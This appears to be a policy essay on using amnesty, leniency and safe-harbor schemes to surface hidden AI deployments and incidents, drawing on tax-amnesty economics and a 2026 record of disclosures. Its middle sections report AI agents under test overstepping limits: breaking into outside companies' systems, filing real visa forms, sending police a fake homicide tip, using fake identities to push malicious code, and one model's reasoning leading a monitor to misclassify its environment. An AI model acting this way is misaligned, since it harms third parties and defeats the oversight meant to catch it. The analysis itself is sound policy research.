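# Amnesty and Self-Disclosure as Tools for Surfacing Hidden AI Deployments

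## What can be hidden about AI, and why leniency might bring it out

Self-disclosure schemes offer lighter treatment to people and organisations that report their own violations, accidents or undeclared activities. Tax authorities run them for evaders, aviation regulators for pilots, and competition authorities for members of price-fixing cartels. Artificial intelligence is a candidate for the same approach because much of what matters about it is hidden. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, increasingly use their strongest models for their own engineering and research, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Governments and the public learn little about this use unless someone discloses it.

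### What can stay hidden, and who can disclose it

A capability is hidden when a developer knows that a model can do something outsiders do not suspect. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, knew of such a capability in a model called Mythos, and chose to publish benchmark results and report a large jump in the model's cyberattack skill before releasing it. If Anthropic had kept quiet, few outsiders could have known.

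An incident is an event that went wrong, such as the 2026 cases in which AI agents under test broke into real companies' systems. An internal deployment is the ongoing use of an AI model inside the organisation that built or acquired it, whether or not the model is ever released. Mythos is an example here too, since Anthropic's staff used it widely late in its development. Some writers count only models that nobody outside the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out publicly sold models that are also used in-house for sensitive work, such as generating training data or maintaining the code that trains the next model.

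The odds of discovery depend on what is hidden. An incident may have a victim who notices it, but a capability or an internal deployment may leave no trace outside the organization.

The organisation itself usually knows the most and has the most to lose. Its employees also know a good deal. In 2024, current and former staff of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). Outsiders can find problems too. David Rein, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, though with access that most outsiders lack. According to Bommasani and colleagues, companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research,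 so a researcher who reports a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit.

### What each kind of offer contains

An amnesty is an offer to waive or cut penalties for past violations that the violator discloses before a deadline. It lets the violator settle the violation knowing in advance what penalty, if any, remains. Tax amnesties are a familiar kind. *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties* (Gil, Holz and colleagues, 2023) counts 184 of them in 84 countries since 2000.

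A safe harbor is a standing rule, with no deadline, that protects conduct or disclosures meeting stated conditions from specified legal consequences. Someone considering disclosure can therefore check the conditions before acting. The term causes some confusion in AI policy because proposals differ on whom it protects. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses it to mean protection for good-faith researchers who report flaws in somebody else's system, while other proposals would protect the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protecting researchers and auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions, provided they test under published rules, disclose responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. It is much more cautious about protecting developers, and warns that broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

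Leniency is a reduced penalty for wrongdoers who report themselves. Authorities often reserve it for the first to report, which leads cartel members to race to confess.

A use restriction bars the authority from using a report as evidence or for enforcement against whoever made it. The penalty remains in place, and the authority can still act if it learns of the violation some other way. De-identification means removing from a report whatever would reveal who made it or whom it concerns. This protects the discloser from customers, journalists and plaintiffs as well as from the regulator. It is probably harder to achieve in frontier AI than among airline pilots, because there are so few frontier developers that a description of the accident may be enough to identify the company.

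### The price at which a violator reports

The standard economic account of self-reporting comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They start with an authority that cannot look at everyone. It examines each firm with probability p, the detection probability, and imposes a penalty F on any violator it finds. A violator who keeps quiet therefore faces an expected penalty of pF. Now the authority adds an offer: report the violation, pay a reduced penalty R, and skip the examination. A violator who cares only about average cost will report when

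R ≤ pF

Suppose the full penalty F is $10 million and the probability of being caught p is 0.2. A violator who stays silent then pays $2 million on average, so any reduced penalty up to $2 million brings violators forward.

Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting R exactly equal to pF. A firm deciding whether to break the rule compares its gain with the lower of two penalties, R if it reports and an expected pF if it stays silent. When these are equal, the offer doesn't change which firms violate. But it makes enforcement cheaper, because the authority no longer has to examine firms that report. Suppose 30 out of 100 firms are in violation. Without self-reporting, an authority that examines a fifth of all firms examines 20. With it, the 30 violators report, and the authority examines a fifth of the remaining 70, which is 14.

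A more generous offer would weaken deterrence, because firms can see it before they act. If the penalty for reporting is R = 1, every violator still reports, but a firm that would gain 1.5 from the violation, and was previously deterred by an expected penalty of 2, now commits it, reports it and keeps the difference. Kaplow and Shavell add that the generosity makes enforcement cost more than necessary. If violators would still report at a slightly higher penalty, the authority is examining more firms than it needs to and could lower p without losing any reports.

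Once every violator reports, the remaining examinations turn up only innocent firms. The authority still has to carry them out, because violators report for fear of being caught and would soon stop if the examinations ended.

How much enforcement effort self-reporting saves depends on how the authority detects violations. In an examination, the authority does not know whether a given firm has done anything wrong. In an investigation, it knows that something happened and is looking for the culprit, so one confession ends the search, and the reduction in penalty should shrink as the authority gathers evidence. When officers watch for violations, as police do at the roadside, a confession saves almost no effort because the officers have to be there anyway. Undeclared AI capabilities and internal deployments seem to call for examinations, while an attack by an AI agent with an unidentified operator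 calls for an investigation.

Self-reporting has other benefits. A violator who dislikes risk will pay somewhat more than pF for certainty. Early reports can also limit the damage, a point Kaplow and Shavell make only in a footnote about toxic spills. For AI, that point may matter more than their theorem. Their measure of welfare includes the violators' gains, the harm and the cost of examinations, but does not separately count the value of what the authority learns. A government whose main aim is to find out what AI systems are doing could reasonably set R below pF and accept some loss of deterrence in exchange for the information.

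Kaplow and Shavell also ask why so many violators stay silent. Some underestimate the chance of discovery or the size of the penalty. Some do not know they have broken a rule, like a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is regulated. Others know from their own circumstances that discovery is unlikely, which seems true of a company running an undeclared model on its own computers. Kaplow and Shavell think the discount is also often too small, because authorities tend to offer modest reductions even when punishment is far from certain.

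### When the penalty is the smaller part of the bill

The basic model leaves out everything a disclosure sets off besides the official penalty. Follow-on costs, written L here, include lawsuits, other agencies' penalties, lost business and bad publicity. Assume for simplicity that L is the same whether the firm reports the matter or the authority finds it. Reporting then costs R + L for certain, while silence costs F + L with probability p, and the firm reports when

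R + L ≤ p(F + L)

With F = 10 and L = 5, the condition works out as follows.

| Detection probability p | Expected cost of silence, p(F + L) | Highest R at which the firm reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.33 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 15 | 10 |

At p = 0.2, even a full waiver is not enough, because the firm would still lose 5 by reporting and only 3, on average, by keeping quiet. The authority would have to pay it 2 to come forward. At p = 0.6, any reduced penalty up to 4 works, and a penalty of exactly 4 leaves deterrence unchanged. A full waiver breaks even at p = L/(F + L), which here is one in three.

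Follow-on costs can be far larger than that. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examines 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. The reputational loss, meaning the present value of lower sales and higher contracting and financing costs, was more than 7.5 times all legal and regulatory penalties. If L is 7.5 times F, a rational firm would accept a complete waiver only if the chance of discovery exceeded about 88%. That figure is probably too pessimistic for AI, because the authorities had pursued these firms for misleading investors they depended on, and a developer that volunteers an accident might lose less.

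How much a voluntary, confidential report reduces follow-on costs matters a great deal. In the earlier hopeless case, where p = 0.2, if such a report brings follow-on costs of 2.5 instead of 5, silence still costs 3, so the firm now reports at any R up to 0.5 and a full waiver works. Confidentiality, use restrictions and de-identification can therefore make reporting worthwhile where no cut in the official penalty could, because they lower L.

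Charnock and colleagues say developers fear that competitors will learn of a new training run, that rivals will copy the way a company uses its models, and that regulators will take an interest in how little humans supervise those models. They propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. They concede that this cannot stop a regulator from finding a practice alarming, but argue that a developer still benefits from catching problems early. That may be true, but a developer can look for its own problems without telling anyone.

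The other route is to raise p, which employees and outside finders can help do. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes bounties to encourage whistleblowers to report material omissions, alongside technical methods of accounting for a company's computing power. A company that believes its engineers may report an undeclared deployment faces a higher p, and may prefer to disclose the deployment first.

### One-off amnesties and standing rules

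An unexpected amnesty can affect only past conduct, since no one breaks a rule in order to benefit from it. So governments like to say that an amnesty will never be repeated. Leonard and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy*, doubt that governments can make this promise credible, because if an amnesty made sense once, it could make sense again. Political incentives make the promise even less credible, because the administration that grants the amnesty gets the benefits and leaves many of the costs to its successors.

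In their account, a one-off offer works because tougher enforcement follows it. The package "twists" the schedule of penalties, lowering them now and raising them later. The worked example shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose the authority waives the whole penalty until a deadline and credibly promises to raise p from 0.2 to 0.6 afterwards. A firm that comes forward in time pays 5 in follow-on costs, against an expected 9 if it waits. The firm would stay hidden without the extra enforcement, because its expected cost of waiting would be only 3, or without the waiver, because reporting would cost it 15.

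Gil and colleagues tested both halves of that message with the Dominican Republic's tax authority, which sent different letters about a 2020 amnesty to randomly chosen groups among about 125,000 tax debtors. A letter saying that this was the last chance of a discount raised the share who joined by about one percentage point, from 18.3%. That was statistically no better than a plain reminder, and average payments did not measurably rise. A letter warning that failure to pay could mean prison raised average payments by about a quarter. The last-chance letter raised participation by about five points among the largest employers. Smaller debtors may have had good reason to doubt that this was the last chance, since the country had already held amnesties in 2001, 2007 and 2012.

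Everyone can plan around a standing amnesty, including people deciding whether to break the law in the first place. Andreoni (1991), in *The desirability of a permanent tax amnesty*, notes that governments have adopted such rules anyway. From 1919 to 1952, the US tax authority promised criminal immunity to evaders who came forward and paid. In Andreoni's model, a permanent amnesty increases cheating, but mainly among people who are likely to use the amnesty later, and the tax system can still end up both more efficient and fairer. This is because the amnesty works as a kind of insurance. A cheat who later has bad luck can no longer bear the risk of an audit, and pays the tax to be rid of that risk. This mechanism suits households better than large AI companies, which have other ways to absorb a shock.

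*Dynamic Amnesty Programs* (Kapon, 2022) finds that when a regulator can commit to an amnesty schedule in advance, the best schedule can run in cycles, with the offer growing more generous until it reaches a limit and then starting over. Offenders with little to gain from their offence report at any time, while those with the most to gain wait until the end of each cycle. If AI developers behaved the same way, they would disclose the most valuable hidden systems last.

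### No duty, nothing to forgive

All of these offers except de-identification and the shield for outside researchers presuppose that the discloser has, or may have, broken a duty. If the law does not require a company to declare the models it uses internally, then F = 0 and there is no penalty to waive. With F = 0 and R = 0, the condition above becomes L ≤ pL, which fails whenever detection is less than certain. A company with something embarrassing to reveal and no duty to reveal it therefore does better to wait than to disclose.

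California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular summaries. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that developers have wide discretion over what these reports contain, especially under SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A developer that omits an awkward fact it wasn't required to report has committed no violation, so an amnesty would offer it nothing. Employees face a similar gap. Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law.

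A legislature that wanted an amnesty for undeclared AI systems would therefore first have to require declaration, in terms precise enough for a company to tell when it had failed to comply. A requirement alone would not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, and suggest that reporting systems may work better with safe harbors or other incentives.

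## What AI companies disclosed about their agents' break-ins in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that AI agents under test had got into other organisations' computer systems. These were control incidents, events in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. The companies probably did not have to report them. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), US state laws arguably did not cover even the July attack by OpenAI's agents.

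The 2026 record therefore gives some idea of what companies disclose when nobody has promised them leniency. Four dates matter in each case: when the incident happened, when the company detected it, when it told those affected or the government, and when the public learned of it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into part of the production systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and on a stronger research model that it never meant to release. About 700 agents took part, according to an analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, summarised in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

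Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. Nobody connected this with Hugging Face until 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

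Counting from 11 July, OpenAI took eight days to detect the problem, one more to tell Hugging Face and one more to tell the public. That looks quick, but the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August contains earlier dates:

- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team saw some of this happening.
- On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
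- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed its hacking evaluations two days later.

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Counting from 26 May, the public waited 56 days for disclosure. OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped what the agents' communications meant. There is therefore no single date on which the company knew, since an engineer may have seen the evidence in May, while the people with the authority to disclose it did not understand it until July.

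### Anthropic's disclosures from July to October

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside evaluation partner had left a connection open. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone undetected for 85 to 114 days. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

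The search had covered 141,006 test runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic's staff found a set that the search had skipped, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, at least 221 days after it happened. By then the company had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

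In the September post, Anthropic also corrected its July account. It had originally described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose. Such a mistake seems acceptable in exchange for a faster report, but any scheme that rewards early reports will have to let companies correct them without treating the first version as a lie.

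A third batch of disclosures followed on 9 October. One Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and none were processed. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, a day before the public learned of it.

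Another model was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of a test when it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay, 72 days, came before Anthropic found the tip.

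The same October report described models getting into a university's server and using data from a state agency without paying the required fee. Anthropic considered the incidents it covered much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

### Meta, Google and what outsiders found

Much less is public about the other two companies. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said that one of its models had also hacked a real system during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

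Google's Gemini got into websites belonging to three real companies during a test in May. Google says the model stopped each time. The company disclosed the incident in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked it for comment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) puts Google's silence at nearly two months. Since the test took place in May, that count presumably starts in late July, perhaps because Google learned of the incident around then, when OpenAI and Anthropic were making their own announcements.

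Fischer and Presta also describe a second OpenAI case, in which an agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before telling the Australian government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. It had waited to finish its investigation, roughly the opposite of what Anthropic had chosen to do in July. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead.

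The UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for the British government, disclosed another set of incidents on 4 August, a week after the tests in which they occurred had ended. In those tests, run from 25 to 28 July, it deliberately gave internet access to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Some agents created fake identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute had not told the models to avoid the internet, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes, so these incidents are not quite comparable with the others.

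On 4 September, an outside report described a swarm of agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI then confirmed that its models were involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Reuters reported in November that AI companies had often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them (*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

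### How long the delays were, and where they arose

Where a source gives only a month, the last column shows the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Case | Happened | Company detected it | Told those affected | Public learned | From event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest |
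| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 221–251 days |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 131–161 days for the first |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 83 days |
| Google, three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | By 19 September | Up to 141 days |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August | Unknown |
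| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | Unknown | About a month before it told the government | Unknown | By 23 September | Unknown |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September | Unknown |
| UK institute's tests | 25–28 July | The institute found it | Unknown | 4 August | 7–10 days |

In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before the company knew about the incidents. The police tip took 83 days to become public, and Anthropic was unaware of it for the first 72. Anthropic was unaware of the earliest of the three incidents it disclosed in July for at least 85 days, then took six days to publish it. In OpenAI's Medicare case, by contrast, the company knew for a month before disclosing.

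In September OpenAI pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026), which also reported six new incidents. If the same deadline had applied to every company all year, counted from detection, the Hugging Face disclosure would have met it at two days, Anthropic's July disclosure at six, and the police tip at eleven. The Medicare case would have missed it, and so would Google's if Fischer and Presta's figure is right.

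The pledge would have caught some delays in disclosing break-ins the company already knew about, but it would have done nothing about the months in which nobody there knew. Its effect also depends heavily on what counts as detection. If the disclosure period for the Hugging Face break-in had started with the security alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have had to disclose by 9 July at the latest, two days before the break-in began.

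### What the record leaves out

The cases above are a minimum. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that until the summer of 2026 the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. The same post reports that models had exploited several misconfigurations in their test environments without compromising anything outside. Some of those were presumably near misses, events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. Anthropic published no dates for them.

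Even a very large search can miss incidents it wasn't designed to find. Anthropic announced the result of its 481-million-transcript scan on 9 September but didn't find the false police tip until 28 September. A search for break-ins can easily miss a tip submitted through a web form. Monitoring tools can also miss incidents they are meant to catch. When Anthropic tested one set of monitors on its known incidents, they missed the one in which Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

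OpenAI's account has different gaps. In an update on 28 July, it said its review was finding a small number of cases in which models had used other people's accounts on public services, a few of them in evaluations unrelated to Hugging Face. It asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and June. Anthropic's later agreement with METR lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

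Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, tried to get a fuller count in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered when asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, and had not confirmed that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic announced that there had been others.

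Lemieux and Abouzeid, who coded 18 incidents from this period, warn that the record includes only disclosed incidents and so cannot show how often such events occur. It also cannot show what share of detected incidents companies disclose, because it omits any that a company detected and successfully concealed.

### Do companies disclose anyway, or only what is about to come out?

Anthropic's record is the best evidence that companies will disclose without an amnesty. The organisations it could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. The police had filed the tip as spam, and its sender had left the name and contact fields blank, so it is hard to see how anyone would have traced it to Claude. In the notation of the previous section, Anthropic disclosed even though p looked low and F was close to zero because there was probably no duty to report.

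The simple model has no room for that, but a small change makes room. Let B be whatever a company gains from disclosing, such as a reputation for candour. With no penalty at stake, disclosure costs L − B and silence costs pL on average, so the company discloses when

B ≥ (1 − p)L

With follow-on costs of 5 and a detection probability of 0.2, disclosure is worthwhile only if its benefit is at least 4. At a detection probability of 0.9, a benefit of 0.5 is enough. Anthropic had something to gain from disclosing in July. Its post listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, starting with the fact that Anthropic had found them itself before the victims did. Disclosing second and looking more careful than the first company may be a large benefit.

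Other cases fit the more cynical view that companies disclose mainly what is about to come out. Google commented when a newspaper contacted it. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident after someone else had published it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI acted quickly once it made the connection, but the victim had already found the address of an OpenAI server, so p was close to 1 and silence would have gained the company very little. We can therefore infer almost nothing from that disclosure about what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

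Anthropic was also more likely to be found out than it might seem, at least over the break-ins. All four happened in evaluations that the same outside partner had built, so at least one other company had access to some of the evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* refers to the site's summer coverage of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor", which suggests that one developer's disclosure could have exposed the others. The fourth break-in surfaced while Anthropic was preparing material for an outside reviewer. The risk of exposure does not make Anthropic's disclosures insincere, and it does not explain why the company disclosed the visa applications or the police tip, which seem to have been unlikely to come out otherwise. But Anthropic's candour has been tested for only a few months, during which journalists, legislators and rival companies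 were all looking for such incidents.

Some companies disclose some incidents that would probably have stayed hidden, and others wait until they have no choice. One disclosure also seems to lead to more. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, and Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents otherwise. Whether companies keep disclosing may depend on the response they get. So far Anthropic has received a congressional complaint that its answers were insufficient, a public rebuke from the police, and a White House demand for immediate notification.

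An amnesty could improve those terms, but a company cannot report what it has not detected. In the case of the police tip, a promise of leniency could have shortened the nine days between discovery and the call to Philadelphia, but it could have shortened the 72 days before discovery only by giving the company a reason to search its logs. A company that expects trouble from whatever it finds has some reason not to look, and leniency would weaken that reason. A government could go further by offering protection only to companies that keep complete records of their agents' actions and search them regularly.

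## Tax amnesties and undeclared offshore accounts

For decades, Americans who hid money in foreign banks ran little risk of being caught. US banks report their customers' earnings to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but foreign banks had no such duty, and secrecy laws in many tax havens kept American investigators out. A government that wants to know which AI models companies are running on their own computers is in roughly the same position. From 2009 to 2018, the IRS offered reduced penalties to account holders who came forward. In *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020) used tax records to work out how many people disclosed their accounts, and found that most had done so outside the program.

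### How the US programme worked

According to *Offshore Tax Evasion* (2013), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the IRS would pick out a group of likely evaders, obtain some of their names, publicise that it had them or soon would, and then announce its terms for coming forward. The best-known set of names came from the Swiss bank UBS. An employee, Bradley Birkenfeld, revealed that the bank was helping Americans evade tax, and in July 2008 a federal judge let the IRS demand information about UBS customers it could not yet name. The IRS sought information on about 52,000 customers and eventually got details of about 4,450 accounts.

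The Offshore Voluntary Disclosure Program opened in March 2009. As Johannesen and colleagues describe it, an account holder went through these steps:

1. Apply before the October deadline. Anyone already under investigation was ineligible.
2. Send the IRS a letter with identifying information and details of the foreign accounts.
3. Once cleared, file complete and accurate returns for the previous six years, and name the banks and advisers involved.
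4. Pay the tax owed for those years with interest, a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, and a further penalty of 20% of the value of the hidden assets.

In return, the account holder escaped criminal prosecution and the much higher ordinary penalties. The median account in the programme held about $570,000, so the 20% asset penalty on it was $114,000. Outside the programme, someone who had wilfully hidden the same account could owe half its balance, $285,000, for each violation. Owners must report foreign accounts every year, so failing to report for two years could in principle cost them the whole balance.

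The terms were still harsh for people who had evaded little. *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2015) reports a median bill of about $16,000 for tax and interest, and a median asset penalty of about $108,000. GAO's auditors also read applications from immigrants who said they had never heard of the reporting rule. The IRS later offered a separate, streamlined procedure for people who might not have known their obligations. About 65,000 people used it, more than the total who joined the main programme.

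The IRS reopened the main programme twice, at a higher price each time:

| Round | Open | Penalty on hidden assets | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | March to October | 20% | About 15,000 |
| 2011 | February to September | 25% | About 18,000 |
| 2012, modified in 2014 | January 2012 to September 2018 | 27.5% at launch | About 23,000 by March 2018 |

When the IRS (2018) announced the closing of its offshore voluntary disclosure program, it counted more than 56,000 participants and $11.1 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties. Only 600 people came forward in 2017. *The New IRS Voluntary Disclosure Regime Worth the Price of Admission* (Lee and Kingman) describes harsher terms for anyone who missed the closing date, with penalties of up to 50% of the hidden assets plus 75% of the unpaid tax.

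### Most people disclosed quietly

People in the US with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts must file an annual report listing them. Johannesen and colleagues, several of whom worked at the IRS, linked these reports to income tax returns and to the list of programme participants. About 40,000 US residents disclosed foreign accounts for the first time in each year from 2005 to 2008, and about 90,000 did so in 2009. They estimate that the crackdown led to the additional disclosures, which came from some 50,000 people with accounts worth about $100 billion.

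Only about 15,000 of those people joined the programme. The other 35,000 or so started filing the form as if they had only recently opened the account. The IRS calls it a "quiet disclosure" when someone amends old returns without joining the programme, and Johannesen and colleagues also use the term for people who corrected nothing. Most seem to have corrected nothing, since the number of people who amended earlier account reports outside the programme rose only from about 1,000 a year to about 7,000.

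Some of the 35,000 may have been honest. The IRS had told people who had paid all their tax but hadn't known about the form to file it late, outside the programme. But several patterns suggest that many had been evading tax. First-time reports of accounts in the Cayman Islands rose from about 300 to about 4,500, while Americans living abroad, who have ordinary reasons to hold a foreign account, showed no comparable rise. Johannesen and colleagues also found that the new filers' reported interest, dividends and capital gains rose by about 63% relative to people who had reported the same number of accounts for years, while the new filers' wages barely changed. Most of the extra interest and dividends did not appear on the forms that US banks send to the IRS, so the money was almost certainly abroad.

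A quiet disclosure avoided the back taxes and the penalties, but left the account owner open to prosecution if the IRS noticed. Owners seem to have chosen between quiet disclosure and the programme based on how likely they thought detection was. About 45% of programme participants had a Swiss account, compared with fewer than 10% of quiet disclosers. Accounts in the Cayman Islands, where the IRS was not collecting names, were more common among quiet disclosers. The quiet disclosers seem to have judged the risk well. The IRS had spotted only several hundred quiet disclosures, according to The Tax Adviser's *GAO* (2013), and GAO found many more potential cases when it matched amended returns against other data the IRS already held.

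Johannesen and colleagues estimate that the disclosures raised tax revenue by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year, most of it from people outside the programme. They note that $100 billion was only about a tenth of the wealth that Americans were thought to hold offshore. Their study measures the effect of the whole crackdown, including the UBS case, new treaties with tax havens and the programme itself, so we can't tell from it how many people would have come forward without an amnesty. But 35,000 people disclosed without using the amnesty, which suggests that fear of detection was a major reason people came forward.

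### Argentina's amnesty of 2016 and 2017

Argentina got far more out of an amnesty than the US did. *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets* (Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo, 2025) reports that about 255,000 people and firms declared assets worth $117 billion, or 21% of GDP, between August 2016 and March 2017. Four-fifths of the assets were abroad. Comparable programmes elsewhere had revealed assets worth at most 1.8% of GDP.

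Participants paid a one-off charge, and in return the government forgave their unpaid taxes and fines. The charge on property was 5% of its value. Other assets were charged nothing on small sums, 5% on medium sums and 10% above $50,000, and the 10% rate rose to 15% after the end of December. Most disclosures came in December, just before the increase. Evaders who were caught and had not used the amnesty owed two to ten times the tax they had evaded and could go to prison.

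Generous terms alone do not explain the result, because two earlier Argentine amnesties offered better terms and barely changed what people reported. The 2009 amnesty charged at most 8%, and the one from 2013 to 2015 charged nothing. But by 2016, Argentina had committed to an international system under which tax authorities automatically share data on foreigners' bank accounts, and it was signing agreements with Uruguay, Switzerland and the US. The government advertised this heavily. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo think the expected exchange of data was probably the most important reason for the surge in foreign disclosures.

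The expectation of detection drove disclosure. The information-exchange agreements didn't take effect until 2018, the tax authority made little use of the data for years afterwards, and prosecutions have been negligible compared with the sums disclosed. The expectation also led Argentines to declare foreign property worth 2% of GDP and domestic assets worth more than 3% of GDP, although the agreements covered neither and domestic enforcement had not changed.

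Those last figures also show that the prospect of data exchange cannot be the only cause. Wealthy Argentines trusted the new business-friendly president, the government was cutting the wealth tax and talking of abolishing it, and the tax authority had made the paperwork easy. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo cannot separate the effects of these causes and suspect that they reinforced one another. Argentines also had unusually large sums to disclose, since their offshore wealth was an estimated 36.5% of GDP, nearly four times the world average.

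Nearly all of Argentina's disclosures went through the amnesty, unlike in the United States. This may be partly because paying the amnesty charge cancelled both the unpaid tax and the fines, while Americans had to pay the full back tax plus a penalty.

Argentines' declared wealth was still more than 50% higher five years later, but the government did not keep its side of the bargain. In December 2018 it dropped the plan to abolish the wealth tax, and in 2019 its successor raised the top rate on foreign assets to 2.25%, from a flat 0.25% the year before. People who had declared their foreign accounts were much easier to tax. Some of the very richest appear to have moved their tax residence to Uruguay.

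### Waiting for the next amnesty

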